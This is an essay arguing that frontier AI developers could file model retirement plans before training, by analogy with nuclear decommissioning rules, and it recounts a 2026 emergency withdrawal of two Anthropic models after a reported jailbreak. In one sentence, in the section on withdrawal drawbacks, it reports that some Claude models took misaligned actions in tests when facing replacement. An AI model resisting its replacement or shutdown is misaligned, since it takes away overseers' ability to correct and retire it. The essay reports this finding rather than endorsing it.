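# Nuclear decommissioning plans and the case for AI retirement plans filed before training

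## What a nuclear decommissioning plan is and what retiring an AI model involves

Nuclear decommissioning is the administrative and technical work that allows a regulator to lift some or all of its controls on a nuclear facility. Workers clean or dismantle contaminated structures, send the waste to storage or disposal, and measure how much radioactivity remains. A decommissioning plan explains how the operator will do this work, in what order, and who will pay for it. Regulators ask for a first version before the plant runs, and in some countries before construction begins.

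AI developers withdraw old models, often within about two years of release, but no known law requires them to state beforehand how they will do it, what will happen to a model's files, or how they will free the machines that ran it. One proposal would apply the nuclear practice to AI by requiring developers to file a retirement plan before they start training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.

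### The life of a nuclear facility and its end state

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear safety standards, divides a facility's life into six stages: siting, design, construction, commissioning, operation and decommissioning. Commissioning is the testing of the finished plant before regular service. Because decommissioning counts as a stage of the facility's life, a regulator can reasonably ask about it while the plant is still being designed.

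The end state is the condition a facility must reach for its decommissioning to count as finished. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a British public body, gives two different end states for the sites it is cleaning up in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). At Sellafield, the largest site, it assumes it will demolish everything above ground, remove all contaminated soil and foundations, and control the groundwater, until the site no longer needs a nuclear licence. At the old Magnox power stations, Britain's first commercial reactors, it plans for brownfield land with some safe material left below the surface.

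The required end state also does not depend on how the operator reaches it. Under the 1988 US rule, an operator could dismantle a plant promptly or first leave it standing while its radioactivity decayed, but either way the site had to end up fit for unrestricted use.

### Why planning moved to the start

Many early nuclear sites had no such plan, and the standard example is Sellafield, on the coast of north-west England. Some of its buildings date from the 1940s, according to *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The office has also pointed out that many were built with little thought for how they would be taken down. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority still lacks detailed information on the design of the oldest storage ponds and silos and on exactly what is in them. One silo leaks 2,100 litres of contaminated water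 a day, though the site and its regulators consider the present risk to workers and the public low. At the end of March 2026 the authority put the remaining cost of Sellafield at £190.7 billion, up from £151.2 billion a year earlier. (Most of the spending lies far in the future, and the figure discounted to present value is £82.0 billion.) The public pays most of it. In 2025/26 the government gave the authority £3.1 billion for all its sites, about three times what the authority earned commercially. The lack of a plan does not account for the whole sum. The authority attributes the latest increase mainly to higher construction costs, slower retrieval of waste and the expense of running the site for longer, all of which could also affect a well-documented site.

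In the United States the rule was more of a precaution. In July 1977 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, and others petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) over how operators would guarantee the money for decommissioning. The NRC announced in 1978 that it would reconsider its approach, and it proposed a rule in 1985. After receiving comments from 143 organisations and individuals, it published the final rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, in 1988. *Evolution of NRC Decommissioning Regulations*, a conference paper from the commission, describes these as its first comprehensive regulations on the subject. Before that, NRC staff had settled many questions case by case.

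Much of the argument was over cost. Commenters from the nuclear industry expected decommissioning a reactor to cost between $126 million and $178 million, while others cited figures from $600 million to $3 billion. Critics objected that the NRC's own cost studies used data from small reactors, some of which had run only briefly. One commenter saw no evidence from power reactors that doing without the rule would cause any harm. The NRC conceded that decommissioning was not an imminent safety problem. It went ahead because it expected many more closures, and because experience had shown that incomplete knowledge of a plant's design and history could cause serious difficulties and make cost estimates far too low. The rule therefore required operators to keep the relevant records and arrange the money in advance, but not to design their plants differently. NRC staff could still consider how easy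 a plant would be to dismantle when they reviewed an application to build it.

### What there is to retire

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights, which start out more or less random. During training, software feeds the model text or other data, compares its predictions (such as which word comes next) with the right answers, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The whole process is called a training run, and for a frontier model it can occupy many thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months. Those processors and the data-centre capacity around them are called compute. Laws that single out frontier models usually identify them by the amount of compute used in training.

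Training an AI model produces a set of files. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a consumer portable drive. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. The nuclear comparison is weakest here, because a reactor is in one place and nobody can duplicate it overnight.

To serve a model to users, a company loads the weights into the memory of processors in a data centre and accepts requests over the internet. The processors compute an answer and send it back to the user, who never receives the weights. A popular model runs as many identical copies so that thousands of people can use it at once. Withdrawal ends this access, either on a schedule or in an emergency, but does not by itself alter or delete the weight files.

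Suppose a developer has just released a model and wants to know where all the copies are. A simple inventory would look like this:

- **The developer's own clusters** (groups of linked processors). These hold the finished weights, in use for serving and research, and often earlier versions that the developer saved during the training run in case something failed.
- **Cloud partners.** Their data centres hold the copies that serve customers who reach the model through the partner.
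- **Backups.** These are copies in storage, perhaps at another site, that no user ever reaches.

A developer does not always control when its partners retire a model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a documentation page for customers of its Claude models, distinguishes the platforms Anthropic operates from two that partners operate: Amazon Bedrock, and a version of Claude on Google Cloud that Google manages. Those partners set their own retirement schedules, so a model can remain available on a partner's platform after Anthropic has retired it from its own.

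The inventory grows once other people start building on the model. A derivative is a model made by copying another model, training it further on new data (fine-tuning), or combining it with other software. A related technique, distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up similar abilities, and doesn't require access to the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. After that, nobody has a list of the copies and the developer cannot recall them. A retirement plan for such a model can promise little more than that the developer will shut down its own service and erase its own files.

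### What the developer would file

In its exact form the proposal has three parts. Before a training run for a frontier model starts, the developer files a document that states:

1. how it will withdraw the model;
2. how it will dispose of the weights, whether by deleting them, storing them or publishing them;
3. how it will release the compute, so that the processors and data-centre capacity are free for other work.

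A plan that covered all three would give the model something like the end state in a nuclear decommissioning plan. Nobody could access the model through the developer or its partners, each copy under their control would have been dealt with as planned, and the hardware would be available for other uses.

Companies use the word more narrowly. Anthropic calls a model "retired" when it is no longer available and requests to it fail. Claude Opus 4 retired in this sense on 15 June 2026, two months after the company declared it deprecated, its term for a model that still works but has a retirement date. Anthropic says it retires old models because it needs capacity for new ones. It has also committed to preserving model weights for the long term, and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. So when a model "retires" in this sense, access ends and its compute becomes available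 for other models, but the weights still exist. From here on, withdrawal means the end of access, and retirement means the whole process of withdrawal, disposal of the weights and release of the compute.

Training a model corresponds roughly to construction in the IAEA's stages, testing to commissioning, and serving users to operation. But a new reactor's structures are not radioactive until it has run, whereas someone can copy or steal a model's weights as soon as training has produced them. That is a reason to ask for a retirement plan before training rather than before release. A careful developer would also stop to think before starting a large training run anyway. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide aimed mainly at developers of the largest models, recommends that companies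 go through the most important risk-management steps whenever they decide whether to proceed with a major stage of development or a major investment in it. However, before training nobody knows quite what the model will be able to do, so a plan written then may be mostly guesswork.

### Filing, review and approval

How heavy the duty would be depends on what the regulator may do with the plan.

Filing means that the regulator receives the plan. Officials can check that the document exists and later compare it with what the developer did, but the developer may start training immediately after filing. Under review, the regulator also reads the plan and comments on it. A developer that ignored a serious comment would have to explain why if something went wrong, but it would still decide for itself whether to train. Under an approval requirement, the regulator can refuse the plan, and training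 cannot start until the regulator approves it. Requiring approval of the retirement plan before training would in effect create a licence to train.

People who argue about "requiring a plan" can easily mean different requirements. An objection to licensing has little force against a rule that only requires developers to file a plan. But such a rule gives no one the power to stop a developer whose plan is bad, which some of its supporters may expect.

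The American rule of 1988 required two documents at different times, as the NRC explained in the Federal Register. The "decommissioning funding plan" came early in a facility's life and set out how the operator would secure the money. The "decommissioning plan" came when the operator decided to give up its licence, and it described the method, the safety controls and the final radiation survey. This later plan needed the NRC's approval, which the NRC would give if the operator showed that the work would be safe. Reactor operators had to submit it within two years after permanent shutdown, according to the Federal Register notice of the NRC's 1996 amendments. The detailed technical judgement therefore came at the end, when people could inspect the plant's actual condition.

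Approval also takes time. Spending decisions above £100 million at Sellafield need approval from the site's own board, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a government department and the Treasury. The National Audit Office found that twelve such decisions approved in 2022–23 and 2023–24 took 8.6 months on average, and the fastest took 4.1 months. These were budget decisions involving several bodies, so they do not predict how long an AI regulator would take to review a retirement plan. But 8.6 months is a long time for the AI industry. Anthropic appears to have released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026, judging by the earliest retirement dates it lists, which seem to fall a year after release. Some of those versions may not have had a full training run of their own.

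## How a nuclear plan is filed, reviewed and approved

Under the international standard, the operator submits an outline decommissioning plan before the plant runs, and the regulator reviews it. A detailed plan doesn't need approval until the plant has shut down, which may be sixty years later. Britain is stricter and requires approval before the main construction work. Even there, the technical half of what the minister approved for the latest power station does not legally bind the operator.

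### The initial plan

The standard is the IAEA's *Decommissioning of Facilities* (GSR Part 6, 2014). IAEA standards bind the agency itself and the national projects it assists (IAEA, *Decommissioning of Nuclear Power Plants, Research Reactors*, 2018). Otherwise, each country decides how far to adopt them.

Under Requirement 10, the operator submits an initial decommissioning plan together with its application to operate the plant. Paragraph 7.4 gives the plan four purposes:

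1. to identify the options for decommissioning, such as dismantling the plant promptly or letting its radioactivity decay first;
2. to show that decommissioning is feasible;
3. to ensure that there will be enough money;
4. to identify the types of waste that the work will produce and estimate the quantities.

An operator can do all of this without knowing who will cut up the reactor vessel or with what tool. To show feasibility, for instance, it might point to a similar reactor that engineers have already dismantled. Waste is harder to estimate because the amount depends on how long the plant runs and on what leaks or breaks. So the operator keeps updating the plan, and the regulator reviews it about every five years, or sooner if something important changes.

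Under the standard, the regulator approves only the final plan, but it can still refuse the licence application that comes with the initial plan. The agency's licensing guidance also recommends that regulators authorise a facility only after checking, among other things, the applicant's financial arrangements for decommissioning. In practice, a weak funding section could probably stop a plant from opening, but a vague section on dismantling probably would not.

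### What the regulator looks at before construction

That guidance is the IAEA's *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations*, which revises a 2010 guide. The January 2026 draft had reached the last round of endorsement, so the published wording may differ slightly.

Under the draft, decommissioning is first considered at the design stage. The applicant should verify that it has adequate arrangements for decommissioning and for the resulting waste, and the regulator should review the applicant's findings. Before granting a construction licence, the regulator should also look at how the applicant will organise and finance decommissioning. But the initial decommissioning plan is not due until just before the first nuclear material arrives on the site, when construction may be almost finished.

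This timing makes some sense for a reactor, because an owner who abandons the project before the fuel arrives can hire an ordinary demolition firm. AI training has no comparable period, because the weights are at risk as soon as they exist.

The draft lists five things that the initial plan should demonstrate, and four of them are about money:

- Enough money will be available when operation ends, including money for spent fuel, for waste disposal and for any research that a first-of-a-kind design needs.
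- The operator has estimated the liability at current prices, with an adjustment for inflation up to the expected end of the licence.
- A mechanism exists for building up the money over the plant's life, and for making it available if the plant closes early.
- Where necessary, the law protects the money from other uses.
- The operator has a process for developing the plan further.

The explanation of that last item goes a little beyond the 2014 standard by recommending that the operator review the plan periodically and submit it "for approval by the regulatory body". This could mean that the regulator approves each new version, or only that it approves the plan eventually. A country that wanted approval earlier than the standard requires could cite this passage, but the guide contains only recommendations.

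Some preparation can only be done before the plant runs. Before commissioning, the operator measures the radioactivity already present around the site, and the draft recommends including samples of the concrete used in construction. Rock, soil and concrete are all naturally slightly radioactive, so without this measurement no one could tell decades later how much of the radioactivity the plant had added, or whether the site had reached its end state.

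### The final plan and the end of the licence

Under Requirement 11 of the 2014 standard, the operator must submit a final decommissioning plan for approval before dismantling starts, typically two to five years after shutdown.

The deadline was disputed while the agency was drafting the standard. GRS's *DS450 Step8 Resolution Table*, a record of comments on a draft, includes a proposal to replace a two-year limit with any period the operator and the regulator agreed on. The drafters rejected the proposal, though the published version is looser. They considered two years good regulatory practice because it limited the transition between operation and dismantling, and they noted that the text already allowed exceptions. A plant in transition earns nothing but still needs guards and maintenance, and the people who know it best are likely to be leaving.

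The final plan must state the chosen strategy, the order and schedule of the work, how the operator will manage the waste, and the proposed end state. The IAEA prefers immediate dismantling. An operator that wants to wait must justify the delay for its own plant, show that the delay would not unduly burden future generations, and explain how it will cope with ageing equipment and the loss of experienced staff.

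The plant stays under licence while the work goes on. Dismantling can create new hazards as workers cut up large components and remove old safety systems, so the operator should update its safety analysis as work proceeds. At the end, the operator submits a final report and carries out a radiation survey. The regulator can terminate the licence only after checking the survey against the agreed criteria.

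The draft guide also warns that a regulator authorising decommissioning should take particular care over how it will make the operator comply, because its usual sanctions may no longer work. During operation, a regulator can threaten to stop the plant or revoke the licence, and either would cost the owner a great deal of money. An owner who has already closed the plant has much less to lose. This is probably the best argument for settling the funding early, and it applies to AI as well, because a developer that is already withdrawing a model has little reason to fear having it barred from service.

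### Approval before construction in the United Kingdom

British law uses the government's leverage while it is still strong. Under section 45 of the *Energy Act 2008*, anyone who applies for a licence to build a nuclear power station must also submit a funded decommissioning programme to the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister responsible for energy. The programme has to contain:

- the steps the operator will take to manage hazardous material during operation, decommission the station and clean up the site;
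- estimates of the costs, chiefly those of decommissioning and clean-up;
- details of any security the operator will provide for those costs.

Under section 46, the minister may approve the programme, reject it, change it or attach conditions. The minister must first consult the nuclear regulator and the relevant environmental regulator, and must give reasons for a rejection. The Act sets no deadline, but the minister must decide without unreasonable delay.

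Section 47 makes it a crime to use the site under the licence without an approved programme. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine, or both. *Funded Decommissioning Programme* (2025), an annex to the Nuclear Liabilities Financing Assurance Board's (NLFAB) advice to the minister on Sizewell C, states that in practice the operator may not begin work on buildings that matter for nuclear safety before approval, for instance by pouring their first structural concrete. This seems to allow earthworks and other preparation.

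When approving a programme, the minister must aim to secure "prudent provision" for the work and its financing. The Act doesn't define the phrase. NLFAB, a committee of outside experts, interpreted it in *Legislative Background* (2025), another annex to its advice. It used the ordinary meaning, which it took to be carefully considering the matter and catering for it. Government guidance also requires the risk that the public will have to pay to be remote, which NLFAB interpreted as somewhere between unlikely and completely negligible.

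The board could apply this test to risks such as poor investment returns or technical surprises, but not to risks that depend on future governments, such as a politically motivated early closure. It left those to the minister. Any plan written decades ahead faces political risks that even a good review cannot test.

After approval, the minister, the operator or anyone else with duties under the programme can propose changes, and the minister can demand information to check whether the provision is still prudent. Since 2011, section 46 of the amended *Energy Act 2008* has allowed the minister to agree in advance to limits on this power. Such an agreement must still leave an adequate way to change the programme if its provision stops being prudent.

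### The approval of Sizewell C

Sizewell C is a planned two-reactor station on the Suffolk coast in eastern England. Its operator issued the first version of its technical plan for peer review on 17 June 2020 and applied for a site licence on 30 June. It then revised the plan to incorporate comments from the peer reviewers, the regulators and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority. Version 3.0 came out in November 2022. The authority reported on that version in January 2023 and sent further technical advice in August. The operator received its site licence in May 2024, and the government published the minister's approval of the programme on 22 July 2025, in a notice titled *Sizewell C*.

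Approval came five years after the first version. The search for investors was also under way during that time, so the review does not account for all five years.

The programme has two main parts. The decommissioning and waste management plan covers the technical side, and the funding arrangements plan covers the money. This division comes from government guidance. The earlier *Decommissioning and Waste Management Plan* for Hinkley Point C, a station of the same design in Somerset, also follows it.

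The technical plan, *Sizewell C Power Station Decommissioning Waste Management Plan* (Widgery, 2022), runs to 111 pages and divides the work into six activities: preparing before closure; managing spent fuel; operating the site and preparing the plant after closure; managing the waste left from operation; dismantling; and clearing the site and releasing it for other uses. Much of the plan is about costs, with whole subsections on changes in the price of storing and packaging spent fuel.

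The plan's estimate for the cost of decommissioning is £7.7 billion in August 2022 money, with an 80 per cent chance that the cost will not exceed £9.2 billion. According to NLFAB's *Decommissioning and Waste Management Plan (DWMP) Analysis*, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority found the plan clear and achievable, and the costs reasonably conservative. It also found that the operator had taken most of the estimates from the Hinkley Point C plan without revising the methods behind them, and that some of the cost data was more than ten years old. The authority accepted the document as a "base plan" but did not formally endorse it. The operator is to produce an "as-built" version around the time of first criticality, when one of the reactors first sustains a chain reaction.

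The strictest of these procedures produced an approved plan before the main construction work, but the technical part was provisional and contained some old numbers, and everyone involved expected to rewrite it before the plant ran. The authority judged the plan good enough for that stage of the station's life, and its recommendations list what the operator should fix next, so I would not call this a failure of the review.

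### Why the technical half is not binding

In *Funded Decommissioning Programme*, the board repeats the operator's reason for leaving the technical plan non-binding. The site licence already obliges the operator to decommission the station, and the plan only describes how the operator proposes to do so. If the operator later finds a better method, it can switch without breaking the law.

There is probably a practical reason too. The funding plan assumes the reactors will run for 60 years. A binding choice of cutting tools or waste containers made in 2022 would commit engineers in the 2090s to methods that might by then be obsolete or considered unsafe.

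The funding arrangements plan is a contract between the operator and a separate company that will hold the decommissioning fund. The minister is not a party to it but has some rights under it, and breaking its terms can be a crime. The drafters also moved some duties about the technical plan into this contract to make them binding on the operator. The operator can change its methods, but it must review the technical plan thoroughly at least every five years once the station is running, adjust it each year for inflation and significant events, and have its cost estimates verified.

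The arrangement has some gaps. A more detailed plan underlies the published technical plan, but it is not part of the approved programme and the board did not review it. The published plan was also outside the board's remit, according to NLFAB's *Guidance Analysis Annex*. The board relied on the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority to review that plan and concentrated on the finances. An inspector from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) looked at aspects of the technical plan while assessing the site licence. The minister had to combine these separate opinions.

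The minister also signed an agreement that limits later changes. A rise in the estimated cost of decommissioning does not by itself entitle the minister to reopen the programme, but the operator's yearly payments into the fund follow the updated estimates. Shanks (2025) told Parliament in *Departmental Contingent Liability Notification* that the public could have to pay up to £12 billion in 2022 money if the protections failed, though he considered that highly unlikely.

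### The United States, Canada and France

Other countries also require a filing at the start and a fuller one at the end, but they differ in how much they require and in who decides. The main rules are in the French Environmental Code, Canada's Class I Nuclear Facilities Regulations, and sections 50.33(k), 50.75 and 50.82 of the NRC's regulations.

| Country | Due at the start | Due at the end | Who decides |
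|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A report on how the operator will assure the money, with the application for an operating licence or a combined licence | A report on planned activities within two years after shutdown, and a licence termination plan at least two years before the licence is due to end | The NRC considers the funding when it licenses the plant. It approves the termination plan but not the activities report |
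| Canada | A proposed decommissioning plan, from the application to prepare the site onwards | A detailed plan, with the application for a licence to decommission | The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, when it decides on each licence |
| France | A dismantling plan setting out principles and stages, with the application to create the installation | A full dismantling file, normally within two years after the operator declares that it will shut down | The government, by decree, after the nuclear safety authority has given its opinion |

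Under the 1988 American rule, the NRC had to approve a decommissioning plan before dismantling began. Since the 1996 amendments, the operator of a power reactor has only had to report what it intends to do, on what schedule and at what expected cost. The NRC holds a public meeting, and the operator may start major dismantling 90 days after the NRC receives the report, provided it does nothing that would prevent the eventual release of the site for unrestricted use or endanger the funding. The NRC must later approve a licence termination plan, which covers the remaining clean-up and the final radiation survey. Arguably this procedure falls short of the international standard, since the operator can take apart much of the plant before the regulator has approved any plan for it.

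Canada and France require a technical outline earlier than the United States does. In both countries, before building a reactor, an applicant must describe how it might be dismantled. The outline can change later, and the detailed plan comes near the end of the reactor's life, as it does in the United States.

These rules are changing, especially in the United States. In March 2026 the NRC issued a new licensing pathway for reactors (Electric Energy Online, *NRC Unveils First New Reactor Licensing Process in Decades to Speed Deployment*, 2026). This is presumably Part 53, a set of rules meant to suit many kinds of reactor. The version the NRC proposed in 2024 still required financial assurance at licensing and detailed plans after shutdown. A May 2025 executive order also required the NRC to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations within 18 months, so the older sections may change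 too. In France, the safety authority merged with its technical institute at the start of 2025, which changed the name of the body that gives the opinion but not the basic sequence.

### Designing a plant to be taken apart

Most of what an operator files at the start is a forecast that it can correct later, but changing the design after the concrete has set is expensive or impossible. Under paragraph 7.1 of the 2014 standard, planning for decommissioning therefore begins at the design stage.

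The IAEA recommends that regulators check whether workers will be able to reach important equipment to dismantle it, and whether the design takes account of how the operator will eventually decommission the plant. For replacing heavy parts during operation, it draws attention to buried pipes, obstructions and the openings that equipment has to pass through. These features also matter during decommissioning. For example, if a steam generator fits through an existing opening, workers don't have to cut it up inside a contaminated building.

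By specifying steel with less cobalt, designers also reduce the radiation dose to the people who will dismantle the reactor, most of whom have probably not been born yet. Steel often contains traces of cobalt, and neutrons from the reactor turn some of it into cobalt-60, which emits penetrating gamma rays and loses half its radioactivity about every five years.

In the United States, the 1988 rule did not cover plant design, but section 20.1406 of the NRC's regulations, added in 1997, requires applicants to describe how their design and operating procedures will make decommissioning easier and minimise contamination and waste as far as practicable. The Sizewell C Project's *Description of Decommissioning*, part of the station's planning application, cites a similar British policy that designers and builders of new facilities should minimise the work and cost of decommissioning. Buyers also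 have an interest in planning for decommissioning. EUR (2016), a common specification by a group of European electricity companies for the reactors they might order, has a chapter on decommissioning that includes an initial plan.

The AI equivalent would be a choice made before training that makes the model easier to retire, such as limiting the number of places that hold its weights and keeping a register of copies from the first day. The register has to start early because a developer cannot reliably reconstruct it later, whereas it can write a withdrawal schedule at any time.

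It is still uncertain how much designing for decommissioning saves. American companies have designed, built and started up only two power reactors under the 1997 rule, the newest units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Those units began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, and nobody will dismantle them for decades.

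## Withdrawing a model from service

AI developers already publish schedules for withdrawing their models, but write them long after training ends. Customers usually get two to six months to move to a newer model. In an emergency, a developer can cut off access within hours.

### Anthropic's schedule

Anthropic divides a model's time in service into four stages. The company fully supports an active model. A legacy model gets no more updates, and the company may deprecate it later. A deprecated model has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. Once the model is retired, any program that calls it gets a 404 error, the standard web response for "not found".

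The company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It announces the date in its documentation and emails customers who use the model through its own API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests to a model). Customers can download a record of their usage to find programs that still depend on the old model. Those who use Claude through a cloud platform have to check which dates apply, since some platforms set their own.

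Anthropic also publishes a partial retirement schedule for models it has no immediate plans to withdraw. At the start of December 2026 it listed sixteen active models, each with a date before which it would not retire them. For Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, that date is 9 June 2027. Anthropic has kept to such dates for at least two models so far. It retired Opus 4 on 15 June 2026, having promised not to do so before 14 May, and Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, the earliest date it had allowed. A model can also stay active after its date, as Haiku 4.5 did when it passed its own on 15 October 2026 and was still active in December.

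Claude Mythos Preview has been deprecated since 9 June 2026, but the published schedule still lists its retirement date as "to be announced". Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice covers only public releases. This gap matters for safety because Anthropic had argued that its first Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly, so outsiders might especially want to see it withdrawn.

Even a planned withdrawal has drawbacks. Users have to adapt to a new model, and researchers can no longer repeat or extend their experiments on the old one. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) also describes a safety risk. In tests, some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

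### How long a model lasts

Anthropic's retirement table does not list release dates, but the names of its older models contain a date, which can be a few weeks before release. Counting from that date gives a rough estimate of service life, which may be slightly too long.

| Model | Date in its name | Retired | Notice | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 189 days | 22 months |
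| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 60 days | 25 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 days | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 62 days | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 61 days | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days | 14 months |

The 2024 models lasted about two years, and the 2025 models little more than one. Anthropic has also shortened its notice, from about six months for the models it deprecated in January and June 2025 to close to the 60-day minimum for every deprecation since December 2025.

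A nuclear regulator reviews a decommissioning plan about every five years. A developer that ran models one after another, each lasting as long as Opus 4, would retire four and be well into a fifth before the first review. Reviews of AI retirement plans would therefore have to follow events in the model's life, such as the end of training, release and deprecation. An AI regulator would also need to handle many plans at once, because a single company has sixteen models in service, some of them variants of the same underlying model.

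### OpenAI and Google

Under the policy in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gives at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model and at least three months' notice for a specialised variant, such as one for coding. Preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its official shutdown date.

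On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from the API on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice instead of the six it promises, unless the company regards these models as specialised variants. A user on OpenAI's developer forum complained that the shutdown was coming "without required notice". These policies are voluntary, and a customer who thinks the company has broken one can mostly just complain or leave, unless a contract provides more.

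Google has come closest to setting a retirement date in advance, and its record shows how hard that is. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2025, Google Cloud listed a retirement date exactly one year later. In April 2026, Google Cloud moved the date to 16 October in its *Vertex AI release notes*, and by May it had changed the date to "not before" 16 October. It also changed its general policy. In March 2026, Google Cloud said that a stable model typically came out with a retirement date, but by May it promised a date only after the next stable version had come out.

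Gemini 2.5 Pro's withdrawal from the Gemini API was less orderly. On 18 September 2026, Google restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users but said they were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* records that notice on 2 November. From 1 December, 29 days later, Google sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model.

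Google often redirects a retired model's requests to another model rather than letting them fail. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 at an introductory price that was meant to last until the end of December, but by 8 October it was already sending the model's traffic to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Argon came out on 13 October as Google's most capable model. Releasebot shows that on 1 December Google announced that Argon's requests would go to another model from 15 December. Google may not have expected to replace 3.7 Flash within eight weeks, given how long the introductory price was meant to last. A developer filing a retirement date before training would have to predict much further ahead.

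Redirection keeps most software running, but the user gets a different model under the old name. Google warned Argon's users that the replacement could do more internal reasoning on hard tasks, which would make answers slower and more expensive. Gemini 2.5 Pro's replacement also handles some requests differently, so programs written for the old model could still break. Redirection would also prevent a regulator from confirming a withdrawal by checking that requests to the old name fail, because the successor might answer them.

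### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and disabled both three days later. The two shared an underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public, with strong safeguards against misuse, particularly for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

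According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon told US officials on the evening of 11 June that it had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. The officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed.

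The rest happened on Friday 12 June (times are US Eastern):

- **1 pm.** The government told Anthropic it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, according to a source at the company. The source said officials gave no further details.
- **5:21 pm.** Anthropic received a directive under US export controls, the rules that restrict which goods and technologies foreigners may obtain. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees.
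- **About 10 pm.** Users lost access to Fable 5.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not require it to cut off. It left its other models running.

Access ended about four and a half hours after the directive. Anthropic was also talking to officials after it learned the controls were coming, so the technical work may have taken much less time. Turning off a model that runs on the developer's own platforms and those of a few partners does not seem technically difficult.

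Restoring access took longer. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American organisations, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. The classifier blocked it in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

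Anthropic could bring the models back quickly because it still had the weights and the capacity to run them. A developer that treated every emergency withdrawal as a retirement and deleted the weights at once would lose that option.

### What the cut-off meant for customers

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic apologised to customers and described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was only three days old, so few businesses can have built much around it. A similar order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would probably cause far more trouble.

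Even so, switching was not always simple. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised affected businesses to look for the model in sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, some of which adopt the latest version by default. It also warned that another supplier's service might keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer stopped it. A company might have to check its contracts, validation procedures or industry rules before moving to a substitute.

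### The lack of an agreed procedure

Nobody had decided beforehand what evidence would justify a withdrawal or how much time a developer should get to respond. Anthropic said the directive did not explain the government's concern in any detail. The company later tested the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that several less capable models could also identify them. Every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. If those tests are right, removing Fable 5 did little to keep this technique from attackers.

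A government official disagreed, telling Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said it would not have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access when officials first raised it. That complaint is reasonable if the danger was real, because a developer could otherwise keep a harmful model online for as long as it disputed the evidence.

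Without published criteria, outsiders had to guess at the motive. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quoted Dean Ball, a former adviser to the same administration, who could not tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or being extremely hawkish about national security. British law, by contrast, requires a minister who rejects a nuclear decommissioning programme to consult the regulators and give reasons. An emergency order can't wait for a long consultation, but the law could still require the government to show its evidence soon afterwards and set a date for reviewing the order.

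Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law. By the day the controls ended, it had started drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic promises to start mitigating the most severe jailbreaks immediately. But the proposal does not give a score at which a developer should withdraw the model, and the dispute on 12 June was about whether to withdraw one.

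### An emergency plan from 2023

Researchers had proposed planning for such emergencies almost three years earlier. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out how a developer could respond if a model proved dangerous after release. They listed five kinds of response:

1. restricting particular users or groups;
2. limiting how often people can use the model;
3. removing or filtering some of its capabilities;
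4. prohibiting certain uses;
5. shutting the model down, by taking it off the market or even destroying it.

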